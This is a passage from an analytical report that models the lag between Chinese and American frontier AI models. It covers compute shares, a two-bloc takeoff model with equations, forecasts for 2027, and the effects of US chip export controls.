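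The supporters' answer fits the longer lags on private tests and long tasks, but they can always say that the effect will come later. The controls are four years old, and the lag has not clearly widened. Supporters should therefore say when they expect it to widen.

#### Predictions for 2027

If compute matters little, public scores should soon converge. Trend lines for the Intelligence Index by the commentator scaling01 show Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models as a group passing American ones late that year. scaling01 does not expect either crossover in general ability, because the ECI trend lines never cross.

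If compute shows later, the lag should widen during 2027. Under the present rules, the compute ratio between the rest of the world and China rises from about 15 to 1 at the end of 2026 to 25 to 1 a year later. With software shared and effective compute growing 7.5-fold a year, the calculated lag rises from

ln 15 ÷ ln 7.5 = 16 months to ln 25 ÷ ln 7.5 = 19 months

so the measured lag should grow by about three months if the other causes stay the same. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

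A forecaster can set thresholds now and check them at the end of 2027:

| Measure | If compute matters little | If compute shows later |
|---|---|---|
| Public indexes | Chinese models level or ahead | Chinese models at least three months behind |
| Private tests | Lag under four months | Lag of nine months or more |
| Access to the best Chinese models | Cheap and widely available | Higher prices or limits on use |

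Better protection against distillation could also produce a long lag, so a long lag alone would not prove that compute was the cause. Limits on model use would be more specific evidence of a chip shortage.

One forecast already looks too pessimistic about China. In July, scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview's ECI score in December 2026, with a 90% interval from early November to late February. Fable 5 scores almost the same as Mythos Preview on the ECI, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5 on the Progress Index in October. If K3.1 Pro also scores above both models on the ECI, Moonshot caught up about six and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced, before the forecast's 90% interval began.

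#### The trend since 2023

The lag fell sharply in 2024. SemiAnalysis found that in December DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o on four benchmarks, seven months after GPT-4o's release, whereas passing GPT-4 had taken 14 months. R1 narrowed the gap further in January 2025, but by the end of that year Epoch AI's measure of the lag was back at about eight months.

In 2026 the lag shrank on nearly every measure. On the Intelligence Index, it had peaked at almost ten months with V3, and yaroslavvb estimated it at 2–3.5 months by June. It fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months in the British cyber tests, and from eight months for V4 to six months for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests.

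Over the same year, the ratio of compute outside China to compute inside it rose from about 10:1 to 15:1, but so far the lag has not grown. That counts against any estimate that derives the lag from hardware alone, though a year is short compared with the time it takes to install chips, run experiments and use the results to train new models.

Public indexes alone would understate the lag for a forecast that starts in December 2026. V4 and GLM-5.2 were about three to six months further behind in CAISI's tests than on the Intelligence Index. Adding that difference to K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag gives roughly five to eight months. This is a better starting value than the three months from the latest index or the 12 to 26 months from the hardware formula.

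## Putting two blocs into a takeoff model

Davidson's model and GATE each have one stock of compute and one level of software. A two-bloc version gives each bloc its own compute stock and software level, and adds a term for the ideas, open models and copied outputs that pass from the leader to the other bloc. It is small enough to run in a spreadsheet, and it can be used to calculate the lag between the blocs.

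### How far a single pool misdates the frontier

Suppose a model predicts that AI will reach some level of ability once compute reaches a certain amount. If the leading bloc holds only a share s of the world's compute, and compute grows by a factor g each year, the bloc reaches that amount later than the world as a whole does:

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln g

With a 72% share and 2.5-fold growth, this gives

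ln(1 ÷ 0.72) ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.33 ÷ 0.92 = 0.36 years

so a single-pool model dates the frontier about four months too early. If software efficiency also triples every year and the leader has all the world's software, effective compute grows 7.5-fold and the error falls to two months. If the leader can use only its own research, its software also falls behind the pool's, and the error eventually returns to four months.

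If a bloc's share of world compute is constant, it can shift the forecast date but doesn't change the growth rate, because it multiplies compute by the same number every year. Ignoring the share causes no error if the forecaster extrapolated from how much compute the whole world had when earlier models appeared, since that method already allows for a constant share.

A change in the leader's share alters both the date and the growth rate. If the share rose from 72% to 80% over four years while the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the leader's compute would grow 2.57-fold a year, and the delay would shrink from 4.3 months to 2.9.

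### The leading developer's fraction

No developer uses all of its bloc's compute. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million), or about 8% of the 21 million H100e sold by then. A model that assigned the whole world's compute to one developer, with no other adjustment, would place the frontier 2.7 years too early. This error is far larger than the error from ignoring the blocs.

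A lab's share of world compute depends on whether the forecaster divides by chips sold or chips running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. On those estimates, OpenAI had 11% to 15% of running compute.

Leading developers' share of the world's compute is growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If the two leading developers began with 20% of the world's compute and their share kept growing by a third each year, they would have 40% in about two and a half years and over 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. A model that extrapolates a leading developer's recent growth without a cap will therefore overestimate how fast the frontier moves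 in later years.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a follow-up to its *AI 2027* scenario, put DeepSeek at barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, which would be about 7% of the compute Chinese firms use. ByteDance and Alibaba probably have more, but they serve many more customers.

### The equations

Let bloc 1 be the leader and bloc 2 China. Four equations are enough:

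Cᵢ(t) = Cᵢ(0) × gᵢ^t

Eᵢ = fᵢ × Cᵢ × Sᵢ

growth rate of S₁ = θ × A₁ × C₁^λ × S₁^(−φ)

growth rate of S₂ = θ × A₂ × C₂^λ × S₂^(−φ) + σ × ln(S₁ ÷ S₂)

For each bloc, C is compute, f is the leading developer's fraction of it, S is software efficiency, and E is the effective compute behind the bloc's best model. The equations assume that both blocs devote the same share of their compute to research and that both leading developers devote the same share of theirs to training, so those shares cancel out in comparisons between the blocs. Growth rates are continuous, so a rate of ln 3, or 1.10 a year, means tripling every year.

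The software equations extend the one in GATE. Research compute replaces research spending, and A is the factor by which AI speeds up research. The last equation adds a spillover term with strength σ, proportional to the logarithm of S₁/S₂. It falls to zero when S₂ catches up with S₁.

Two published models use similar terms. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) suggests an equation for a country that imports its AI:

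rate of change of A = ρ × T × (Ã − A)

Here A is how effective the country's AI is, Ã is the world frontier, ρ is the speed of diffusion and T is openness to trade or the ability to absorb technology. Splitting σ into ρ and T in the same way is useful because secrecy, blocks on distillation and export controls would all lower T without changing ρ. But the equation assumes that the country does no research of its own and has no effect on the frontier, which fits a small importer better than China.

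*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI development, is closer to the two-bloc model. In its model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader, which stops if the follower overtakes. The paper uses this model to study how long a leader could pause without losing its lead.

Another two-country model, *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), simulates how AI affects production in China and the United States. It does not model AI improving itself, so it cannot estimate how far one country would lag behind the other at the frontier.

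### What evidence sets each value

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁, C₂ | Compute that each bloc uses at the start | 15 million and 3 million H100e | Count by use, end of 2025, rounded |
| g₁, g₂ | Yearly growth factor of compute | 2.5 and either 2.5 or 2 | Recent sales; China's additions in 2026 |
| f₁, f₂ | Leading developer's fraction | 12% and 25% | OpenAI's compute; an assumption for China |
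| θ | Basic speed of research | Set so that S₁ triples each year | Efficiency gains between past models |
| λ | How much extra compute speeds up research | 0.3 | Between two published values |
| φ | How quickly improvements get harder to find | 0.25 | Keeps the tripling steady |
| A₁, A₂ | Speed-up from AI researchers | 1 or 2 | An estimate for Anthropic |
| σ | Strength of spillover, per year | 1.2 | Fitted to a seven-month lag |

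The low value for λ is GATE's 0.14. A higher one follows from *Why America Wins*, in which the AI Futures Project estimates that 1,000 times as many top researchers, with the same compute, would speed up progress only 25-fold:

ln 25 ÷ ln 1,000 = 0.47

This figure is for researchers and GATE's is for spending, so neither directly measures the effect of compute. With an exponent of 0.3, a bloc with a fifth of the leader's compute and equally good software does research at 62% of the leader's speed. As the exponent rises from 0.14 to 0.47, that speed falls from 80% to 47%.

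The evidence for A comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI makes total progress, including progress from extra chips, 1.7 times as fast. In the two-bloc model, doubling the speed of software research makes total progress only 1.5 times as fast, so a value of 2 for A is slightly cautious.

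The estimate is for one company at one time, and it was a surprise. Three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

In a full takeoff model, A rises with effective compute instead of staying fixed. The AI Futures Project's model first estimates how much effective compute it would take to fully automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to do this by measuring the factor by which AI speeds up programmers and extrapolating its excess over 1. For example, if the factor rises from 1.5 to 5, the excess rises from 0.5 to 4, which is three doublings.

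### Spillover and concentration can explain the same lag

Seven months is a fair starting lag, given that the best estimates for late 2026 run from five to eight and the average since 2023 is seven. With equal growth in both blocs, the equations give the spillover needed to hold the lag there. The answer depends heavily on the unknown f₂:

| Share of Chinese compute with one developer | That developer's H100e | OpenAI's advantage in compute | Spillover needed (σ) | Time for spillover to halve the software gap |
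|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 450,000 | 4 times | No value is enough | – |
| 20% | 600,000 | 3 times | 5.3 | 1.6 months |
| 25% | 750,000 | 2.4 times | 1.2 | 7 months |
| 30% | 900,000 | 2 times | 0.7 | 12 months |

The table's last column assumes that only spillover closes the gap. A lag alone cannot measure spillover, because a seven-month lag is compatible with very fast copying by an industry whose compute is spread across many developers, or with much slower copying by one whose compute is concentrated in a few. An estimate of the largest Chinese developer's compute would help distinguish these cases more than another benchmark would.

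With a compute fraction of 15%, China remains more than seven months behind even if software is shared perfectly. DeepSeek's fraction may be only half that. The takeoff model could fit DeepSeek's results only if Chinese software were better than American software, or if training on the outputs of American models directly reduced the compute needed, and its equations include neither possibility.

The size of individual data centres is another possible limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Chinese developer with plenty of chips in total might therefore still have to split a large training run across sites.

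### Four cases over three years

The runs below are illustrations, not forecasts. They all start from the values above, with a seven-month lag and American software 36% more efficient than Chinese software. They advance in steps of six months or less.

One step can be checked by hand. American software grows at 1.10 a year. For China, the two sources of growth are

own research: 1.10 × (1 ÷ 5)^0.3 × 1.36^0.25 ≈ 0.73

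spillover: 1.2 × ln 1.36 ≈ 0.37

and they also add up to 1.10, so the software gap stays the same. The factor of 1.36^0.25 is there because easier improvements are still available to the bloc with worse software.

| Case | Lag at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Effective compute ratio after 1 and 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal growth of 2.5 | 7.0 months | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 and 3.3 |
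| Chinese growth of 2 | 7.0 months | 8.5 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 4.1 and 6.9 |
| Automated research in the leading bloc only | 7.0 months | 7.2 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 5.3 and 5.2 |
| Automated research in both, but later in China | 7.0 months | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 4.2 and 3.6 |

#### Equal growth

When compute grows equally fast in both blocs, the gap between them settles at a stable size. A wider gap would strengthen spillover and let China catch up somewhat, while a narrower one would weaken spillover and let the United States pull ahead again through its faster research. China can therefore stay seven months behind indefinitely with a fifth of the compute.

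#### Slower Chinese growth

If Chinese compute only doubles each year, China's lag grows by about a month and a half every year without leveling off. Most of the increase comes from the widening gap in chips, which software spillover cannot close.

To hold the lag at seven months, σ would have to rise from 1.2 to 1.9 immediately and to about 8 after a year. After 16 months, no amount of spillover would be enough, because OpenAI's compute advantage alone would give it a seven-month lead.

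Concentrating Chinese compute in one developer could limit the lag, which spillover cannot do. If the leading Chinese developer's share of the country's compute rose from 25% to 49% over the three years, the lag would reach only 7.5 months. This would work for a few years at most, since the share cannot exceed 100%.

This run's first year is 2026, so it can be compared with what happened. China's compute stock roughly doubled and the compute ratio widened, as the run assumes, but the measured lag shrank on nearly every test. Either Chinese developers concentrated their chips or copied faster, or the tests failed to measure part of the gap, and the model can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

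#### Automated research

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, at the centre of the debate over American technology controls. In the model, doubling the speed of American research raises the ratio of effective compute from 3.3 to 5.3 within a year. Preventing this would require spillover to be four times as strong from the start (σ = 4.8).

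The ratio then stops growing because a wider gap means more spillover and because improvements get harder to find as American software gets better. The second reason depends on A staying at 2. If each doubling of software efficiency raised A by more than about 19%, research would keep accelerating until something else limited it. Lifland and colleagues expect something like this soon. They all forecast that AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

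In the last row of the table, China gets the same speed-up once its best model is as good as America's was at the start. China reaches that point after about six months, and the lag ends up slightly shorter than before. The assumption favours China, because running large numbers of AI researchers takes chips as well as a good model.

### A steady lag can hide a growing lead

If only the leading bloc automates research, the lag barely changes in the first year, although the ratio of effective compute rises by more than half. The lag is measured by comparing today's Chinese model with an American one from before most of the acceleration, so it is slow to reflect the new lead.

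*Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes two measures. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped. In the two-bloc model, catch-up time starts at about 8 months. After a year in which only the leading bloc has automated research, it is between 10 and 11 months, while calendar lag is still 7.2 months.

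To judge whether the United States could pause without losing its lead, a forecaster needs to estimate catch-up time, meaning how long China would take to match the best American models during the pause. Almost all published measurements of the gap between Chinese and American models instead give calendar lag, meaning how long after American models Chinese models reached the same level.

When AI greatly speeds up research, even a short lag means a large gap in progress. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI makes research 10 times as fast in the second quarter of 2027 and 50 times as fast in the third. At 10 times normal speed, a three-month lag equals 30 months of research at normal speed.

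### Claims the model can test

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and evasion of the export controls. Anthropic would benefit from both measures. In the equal-growth case, ending all spillover raises the lag from 7 months to 12 after three years. If Chinese growth is also slower, the lag reaches 14 months after two years and 17 after three.

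The model can therefore produce only the lower part of Anthropic's range, and only under harsh assumptions. Setting σ to zero also removes published research, open models and people changing jobs, even though neither measure would stop them.

Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, holds the related view that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. If so, slowing the United States would also slow China. In the equal-growth case, spillover supplies a third of China's software growth, or nearly half if λ is 0.47. "Largely" looks too strong for software on these values, though a large part of Chinese progress would still depend on the United States.

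Unlike ordinary spillover, theft happens all at once. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI researcher developed in the near future, and maybe the model's weights. A stolen recipe that made Chinese software equal to American software would cut the lag from 7 months to about 5. Half of that gain would be gone six months later unless the thefts continued. Stolen weights would give China the leader's best model immediately, but not the chips to run as many copies of it.

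### AI 2027, "Why America Wins" and Europe 2031

Several scenario writers have divided world compute between the blocs, though without publishing equations like those above:

| Forecast | China's share of world compute | Leading American and Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | About 12% to 13%, by use, until the end of 2027 | Up to 20% and 12% of the world's compute in late 2027 |
| *Why America Wins* | 15% in 2024, then about the same until 2027 | 15% to 20% and 10% |
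| *Europe 2031* | About 11% of power now, 15% by 2031 | Not divided by developer |

#### AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario describes AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In Dean's compute forecast for the scenario, China's share of the world's compute barely changes. American companies stay separate, while China unites its chips in a national effort and devotes 90% of them to developing advanced AI, which raises that effort's share of world compute from 2% to 12%.

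With software shared, a ratio of 20 to 12 gives a lag of

ln(20 ÷ 12) ÷ ln 7.5 = 0.25 years, or 3 months

so the scenario's close race comes mainly from Chinese concentration. That part has not happened so far, as the leading Chinese developers were still separate companies in December 2026.

Dean expected the world to have 40 million H100e at the end of 2026, with Chinese firms using 13% of it, or about 5 million. The later counts put the world total at about 59 million, with 3.6 million in China and perhaps another 1 to 3 million rented abroad by Chinese firms. Dean's forecast was therefore about right for the compute Chinese firms use but too low for everyone else's, which left China's share at about 8% to 11%.

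Dean's forecast is also useful for a value that the two-bloc model holds constant, the share of compute that goes to research. It has the leading company raising the share it spends on experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. With λ at 0.3, this alone would make research

(35 ÷ 4)^0.3 ≈ 1.9 times as fast

or almost as much as the whole effect of automation in the runs above.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. But by November, Lifland and colleagues judged that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

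#### The objection about Chinese production

Critics complained that *AI 2027* had ignored Chinese chipmaking. Its production section follows TSMC and SK Hynix and assumes that the rest of the market behaves similarly. Days after the scenario came out, Huawei announced CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips to work as one large machine. The critics said this showed China could build systems suited to running large reasoning models.

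The scenario's team replied that its split of the world's compute had counted Chinese chips, including domestic production about three years behind Nvidia's. CloudMatrix did not change the team's view because it needs about twice the wafer and memory area of Nvidia's best server for the same performance, and in 2025 it still used Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory.

The critics were right about how the forecast presented production, but the omission had little effect on the numbers, because all Chinese makers together add roughly 1.1 to 1.4 million H100e in 2026, or 3% to 4% of the world's additions. Their point would matter more in a forecast that ran into the 2030s. The authors accept this, and think China would be in a strong position if the rapid acceleration came that late.

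#### Why America Wins

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced chips, China 15% and other countries 10%, and it expected these shares to last. It cited the database of large clusters as support, which puts China's share higher than most other counts do.

The essay's own figures suggest that the shares would not last. It has Chinese companies spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and paying around 60% more for the same compute. New American compute would then exceed new Chinese compute by

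4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times

while the existing ratio was 5. Epoch AI did find that the share of compute owned by Chinese companies had decreased over time.

The essay forecasts a lag of three to six months through 2028. If its two leading projects used the same software, their difference in compute would imply a lag of 2.4 to 4.1 months, so the forecast requires only a small software gap. The essay predicts that this gap will be small because companies in both countries constantly learn or steal one another's methods, and that a crackdown strict enough to stop this would slow the leader's own research.

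The essay is less convincing about talent. It argues that two to four times as many good researchers would barely help China, since even 1,000 times as many would speed up progress only 25-fold. But if the exponent of 0.47 holds for smaller changes,

2^0.47 ≈ 1.4 and 4^0.47 ≈ 1.9

so China's own research would be 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. That is enough to offset most or all of the 38% slowdown that a fivefold shortage of compute causes in the two-bloc model. Talent would still not replace the chips needed for training. The essay also doubts that China has such an advantage, as the United States recruits from the whole world.

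*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario with slower progress, assumes a larger Chinese advantage. From 2028 to 2030, China has a fifth of the compute and capital of the United States but five times the energy, talent and robots. A modeller who adopted those assumptions would have to give each bloc its own research workforce, because compute alone would no longer determine the speed of research.

#### Europe 2031

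The *Europe 2031* compute forecast, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that growth in world compute will slow from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on the machines that print the finest circuits. China's share rises from about 11% to 15% in the forecast, while the United States has a bit less than 70%.

These are shares of electrical power. According to the forecast, China has only about 5% of the world's compute, measured in H100e, because its chips need more power for the same work. If that difference in efficiency lasted, 15% of the power in 2031 would be about 7% of the compute. That is more than double the share China would have in 2030 under the present rules, so the forecast is optimistic about Chinese chipmaking even after converting power to compute.

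The slowdown also lengthens the lag. At a ratio of 5, with software efficiency tripling each year and shared between the blocs, the lag is 10 months when compute grows 2.2-fold a year and almost 15 months when it grows 1.25-fold. A model that holds growth at today's rate leaves out this effect.

### Failures to look for

If China's share of the world's compute stayed at 6% from the end of 2026, it would have about 52 million H100e in 2030 on the central growth path, compared with the 23 million projected under present rules.

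With equal growth, the lag eventually reaches 17 months if the model leaves out software spillover, but is 5 months if spillover is instant and both blocs have the same software. The choice between these assumptions largely determines the result, even when a forecaster doesn't state it.

Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory, but that figure covers only one company's new chips in one year. Using it as the ratio between the two blocs' stocks would put China 100 times behind, instead of the 35 times projected under present rules, and make the calculated lag about six months too long.

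*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* cites a Chinese white paper that puts China's share of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" at 39% and the United States' at 31%. That measure is not compatible with H100e, and no count in H100e gives shares close to these. A takeoff model that used the white paper's figures would start with China in the lead.

*AI 2027* unites China's chips while leaving American ones scattered, which is a legitimate scenario but a poor default. In the two-bloc model, raising OpenAI's fraction from 12% to 24% adds four months to the lag, so a forecaster who tests concentration in one bloc should also test it in the other.

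## Judging whether export controls speed up or slow down the world frontier

A forecaster can estimate what the controls do by running the two-bloc model twice, once with today's compute stocks and once with the stocks that would exist if Chinese companies could buy any American chip they could pay for. Each run gives a frontier date and a lag, and the difference between the runs is the estimated effect. Comparing the years before and after the controls began in October 2022 would not isolate their effect, because the AI boom began soon afterwards and raised chip output, research budgets and Chinese demand.

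### China's purchases in a world without controls

McGuire puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls at 20% to 25%. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 5 million H100e, nearly six times what Huawei will make this year. The effect on everyone else depends on whether chipmakers could have produced 5 million more:

| End of 2026, in millions of H100e | With controls | Without controls, fixed chip supply | Without controls, supply expands |
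|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Rest of the world | 55 | 50 | 55 |
| Ratio | 15 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 |

The controls greatly widen the gap whether or not chip supply can expand. The supply assumption mainly affects whether the controls also give the rest of the world more compute. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the American think tank Institute for Progress, shows the same pattern. If China smuggles 4% of American chips, the American advantage in new compute is 11.7-fold when supply can expand and 11.2-fold when it cannot.

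At 2.5-fold growth a year, the fixed-supply column implies that the controls put the rest of the world 38 days ahead of where it would otherwise be and China about 11 months behind. These figures cover only one year of purchases and assume that Beijing would let the chips in, which is doubtful. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China made its companies keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland.

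The controls affect the frontier through five channels:

| Channel | Effect on the frontier | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips denied to China go to American buyers | Faster while chip supply is fixed | Wider |
| Chipmakers lose Chinese sales and invest less | Slower, over several years | Narrower |
| Chinese developers run fewer experiments | Slower, if Americans use Chinese ideas | Wider |
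| Scarcity leads Chinese developers to more efficient methods | Faster, if they publish them | Narrower |
| China builds a second chip industry | Faster, mostly after 2030 | Narrower |

### What each exported H200 costs the United States

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates how much American compute each H200 sold to China displaces. An H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Nvidia's faster B200 contains eight stacks of the same kind. If memory limits production and every stack would otherwise go into a B200 for an American customer, then each H200 costs

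6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 of a B200

0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations a second

3,375 ÷ 1,979 = 1.7 times the compute that China gains

The ratio is nearly 2 for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3, and about 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200.

IFP calls these figures the maximum trade-offs because they assume that memory makers cannot raise output at all. This assumption was nearly true in early 2026. All three HBM makers had sold out for the year, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. The best evidence is that in March, after making about 250,000 H200s for China, Nvidia reportedly paused production while it waited for Beijing's approval and moved the capacity to Rubin chips for American customers.

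The argument is much weaker for chips that Nvidia had already made. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, when few customers outside China still wanted them. Its combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Selling such a chip to China deprives an American buyer only if that buyer would have paid the Chinese price, about $27,000. IFP itself considers the public evidence of diversion from existing stock weak.

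Even for new chips, not all the lost compute is American. IFP's earlier scenarios assume that 75% of the chips not sold to China go to the United States, which lowers the American loss to

1.7 × 75% ≈ 1.3 times China's gain

The result also depends on d, the share of an H200's parts that chipmakers take from other products instead of producing in addition. Each export changes the world's total compute by

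1 − 1.7 × d, in H100e

The world loses compute if d is above 59% and gains it if d is lower. If supply were fixed, d would be 100%, but that assumption becomes less realistic each year. Samsung plans to raise its HBM capacity by nearly 50% by the end of 2026, and SK Hynix and Micron expect new factories to start mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

The 1.7 ratio applies only under export controls, because the licence rules steer China towards an older chip that provides less compute per stack of memory. Without controls, Chinese companies would choose the same chips as American ones, and the trade-off would be one to one.

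### A worked example with one million H200s

IFP estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of roughly 787,000 to one million H200s. Suppose that China does not get the million, and that American companies get an equal amount of compute instead. At the end of 2025 they owned about 16 million H100e, so the chips add 6%. At 2.5-fold growth a year this is worth

ln(17 ÷ 16) ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.066 years, or 24 days

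Added to a Chinese stock of 1.9 million, the same chips would have been worth

ln(2.9 ÷ 1.9) ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.46 years, or about five and a half months

The American gain and the Chinese loss both depend on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | American gain | Chinese loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 days | 5.5 months |
| Nvidia makes 1.7 million H100e of B200s instead | 40 days | 5.5 months |
| The H200s come from stock that no American wants | None | 5.5 months |
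| Stocks at the end of 2026, with 55 million H100e outside China | 7 days | 3.2 months |
| Software efficiency also triples each year in both blocs | 11 days | 2.5 months |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic get every chip | 80 days | 5.5 months |

The last row is unlikely, because those three developers used less than a third of American-owned compute at the end of 2025. The Chinese loss is at least twice the American gain in every row, because China starts with a much smaller stock.

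### Whether lost sales reduce investment

Sales to China might matter even if Nvidia can sell every chip elsewhere. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, accept that losing a market may not reduce output while factories are full. They argue that it still affects long-term plans, because companies invest more in research when they expect a larger market. They propose stricter controls, with tax credits to make up for the lost incentive.

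A small slowdown in compute growth would eventually cancel the gain from extra chips. In the fixed-supply case, the controls give the rest of the world 10% more compute, and that advantage stays at 10% if China would always have bought the same share. The loss from slower growth, however, compounds each year. If lost sales reduced growth from 2.5-fold to 2.44-fold a year, a change too small to detect in today's data, the advantage would be gone in four years.

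Economists have found clear losses for some exporters, but little sign of lower research spending:

- **Market value and revenue.** Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers went onto export blacklists with similar firms. The affected suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and their revenue, profits and employment fell. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.
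- **Research spending.** CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers 30 leading chip companies. Those affected by the October 2022 controls raised research spending by 68% over two years, compared with 27% for the others. Compton (2026), in *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity*, an undergraduate thesis, found no significant effect of the same controls on research spending.
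- **Trade.** Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found that controls between 2020 and 2023 cut American chip exports to China by 21%, about as much as an export tax of 4% to 7% would.
- **Other markets.** *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026) examines the American controls on Russia in 2014. Affected firms also exported less to other countries and paid lower average wages.

The CSIS result does not show that controls encourage research. The affected companies sell AI chips or the machines for making them, so the AI boom would have raised their research budgets anyway. A fair test would compare them with companies that faced the same demand without controls, but no such companies exist.

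Long estimates a much larger effect. In that model, a complete break with China would cut American chipmakers' research spending by $14 billion a year, or a quarter. The model assumes that companies find no other buyers and always spend the same share of revenue on research. Crosignani and colleagues support the first assumption for earlier controls, as they found that suppliers did not gain new customers at home or in friendly countries within three years. That assumption fits AI chips in 2026 badly, because American buyers are waiting for them. In Long's mildest case, chipmakers lose 10% of their Chinese revenue and research spending falls by only about $1 billion.

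On this evidence, lost Chinese sales have probably had little effect on AI chip investment so far. They would matter more if American demand fell and Nvidia had chips it could not sell.

### Fewer experiments and more efficient methods

American developers can use methods that Chinese companies publish, so slowing Chinese research could also slow the frontier. The exponent of 0.3 from the two-bloc model gives a rough size. With 3.6 million H100e instead of 8.6 million, Chinese research runs at

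(3.6 ÷ 8.6)^0.3 ≈ 77% of its speed without controls

while American research, with 10% more compute, runs about 3% faster. If x is the share of American software progress that comes from Chinese ideas, the two effects cancel when

23% × x = 3% × (1 − x), or x ≈ 11%

If Chinese work supplies more than about a ninth of the ideas behind American progress, the controls slow American software research even though they give it more chips. Nobody has measured this share.

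*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) projects that cutting the United States off from all foreign knowledge would reduce the productivity of American AI innovation, measured by patents, by more than 50%. That estimate covers knowledge from every country, and chip controls don't stop anyone from publishing, so their effect must be far smaller.

Scarcity could also speed up algorithmic progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this among the possible unintended effects of controls, because "constraints" may encourage creativity. To make up for running at 77% speed, Chinese developers would need about 30% more progress from the same compute.

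Responses of that size have happened before. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of goods with military uses. It compared Chinese firms that had imported restricted goods with firms that had imported goods Washington dropped from the list at the last moment. The affected firms raised research spending by 49% and patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications for related technology more than quadrupled.

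The method is strong, but the result applies poorly to AI. A firm that cannot import a machine part can hire engineers to design a substitute, whereas AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) likewise argues that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute but cannot replace it. The evidence on Chinese models' efficiency is also mixed, so it is unclear whether compute scarcity has increased or reduced the number of useful ideas.

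### A second chip industry

The controls also encourage China to build factories that would add to the world's chip supply. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that Chinese makers will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Bonnet and colleagues found that exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by 66% after the American controls, as Chinese buyers switched suppliers.

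The extra compute is still small. Under present rules, China would have 23 million H100e in 2030, or 2.7% of the world's stock. Even if half of China's stock existed only because of the controls, that half would add a little over 1% to world compute. Much of the stock would probably exist anyway, since IFP expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington does. This effect could become important in the 2030s, but it hardly changes the frontier before then.

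### Which assumptions could reverse the sign

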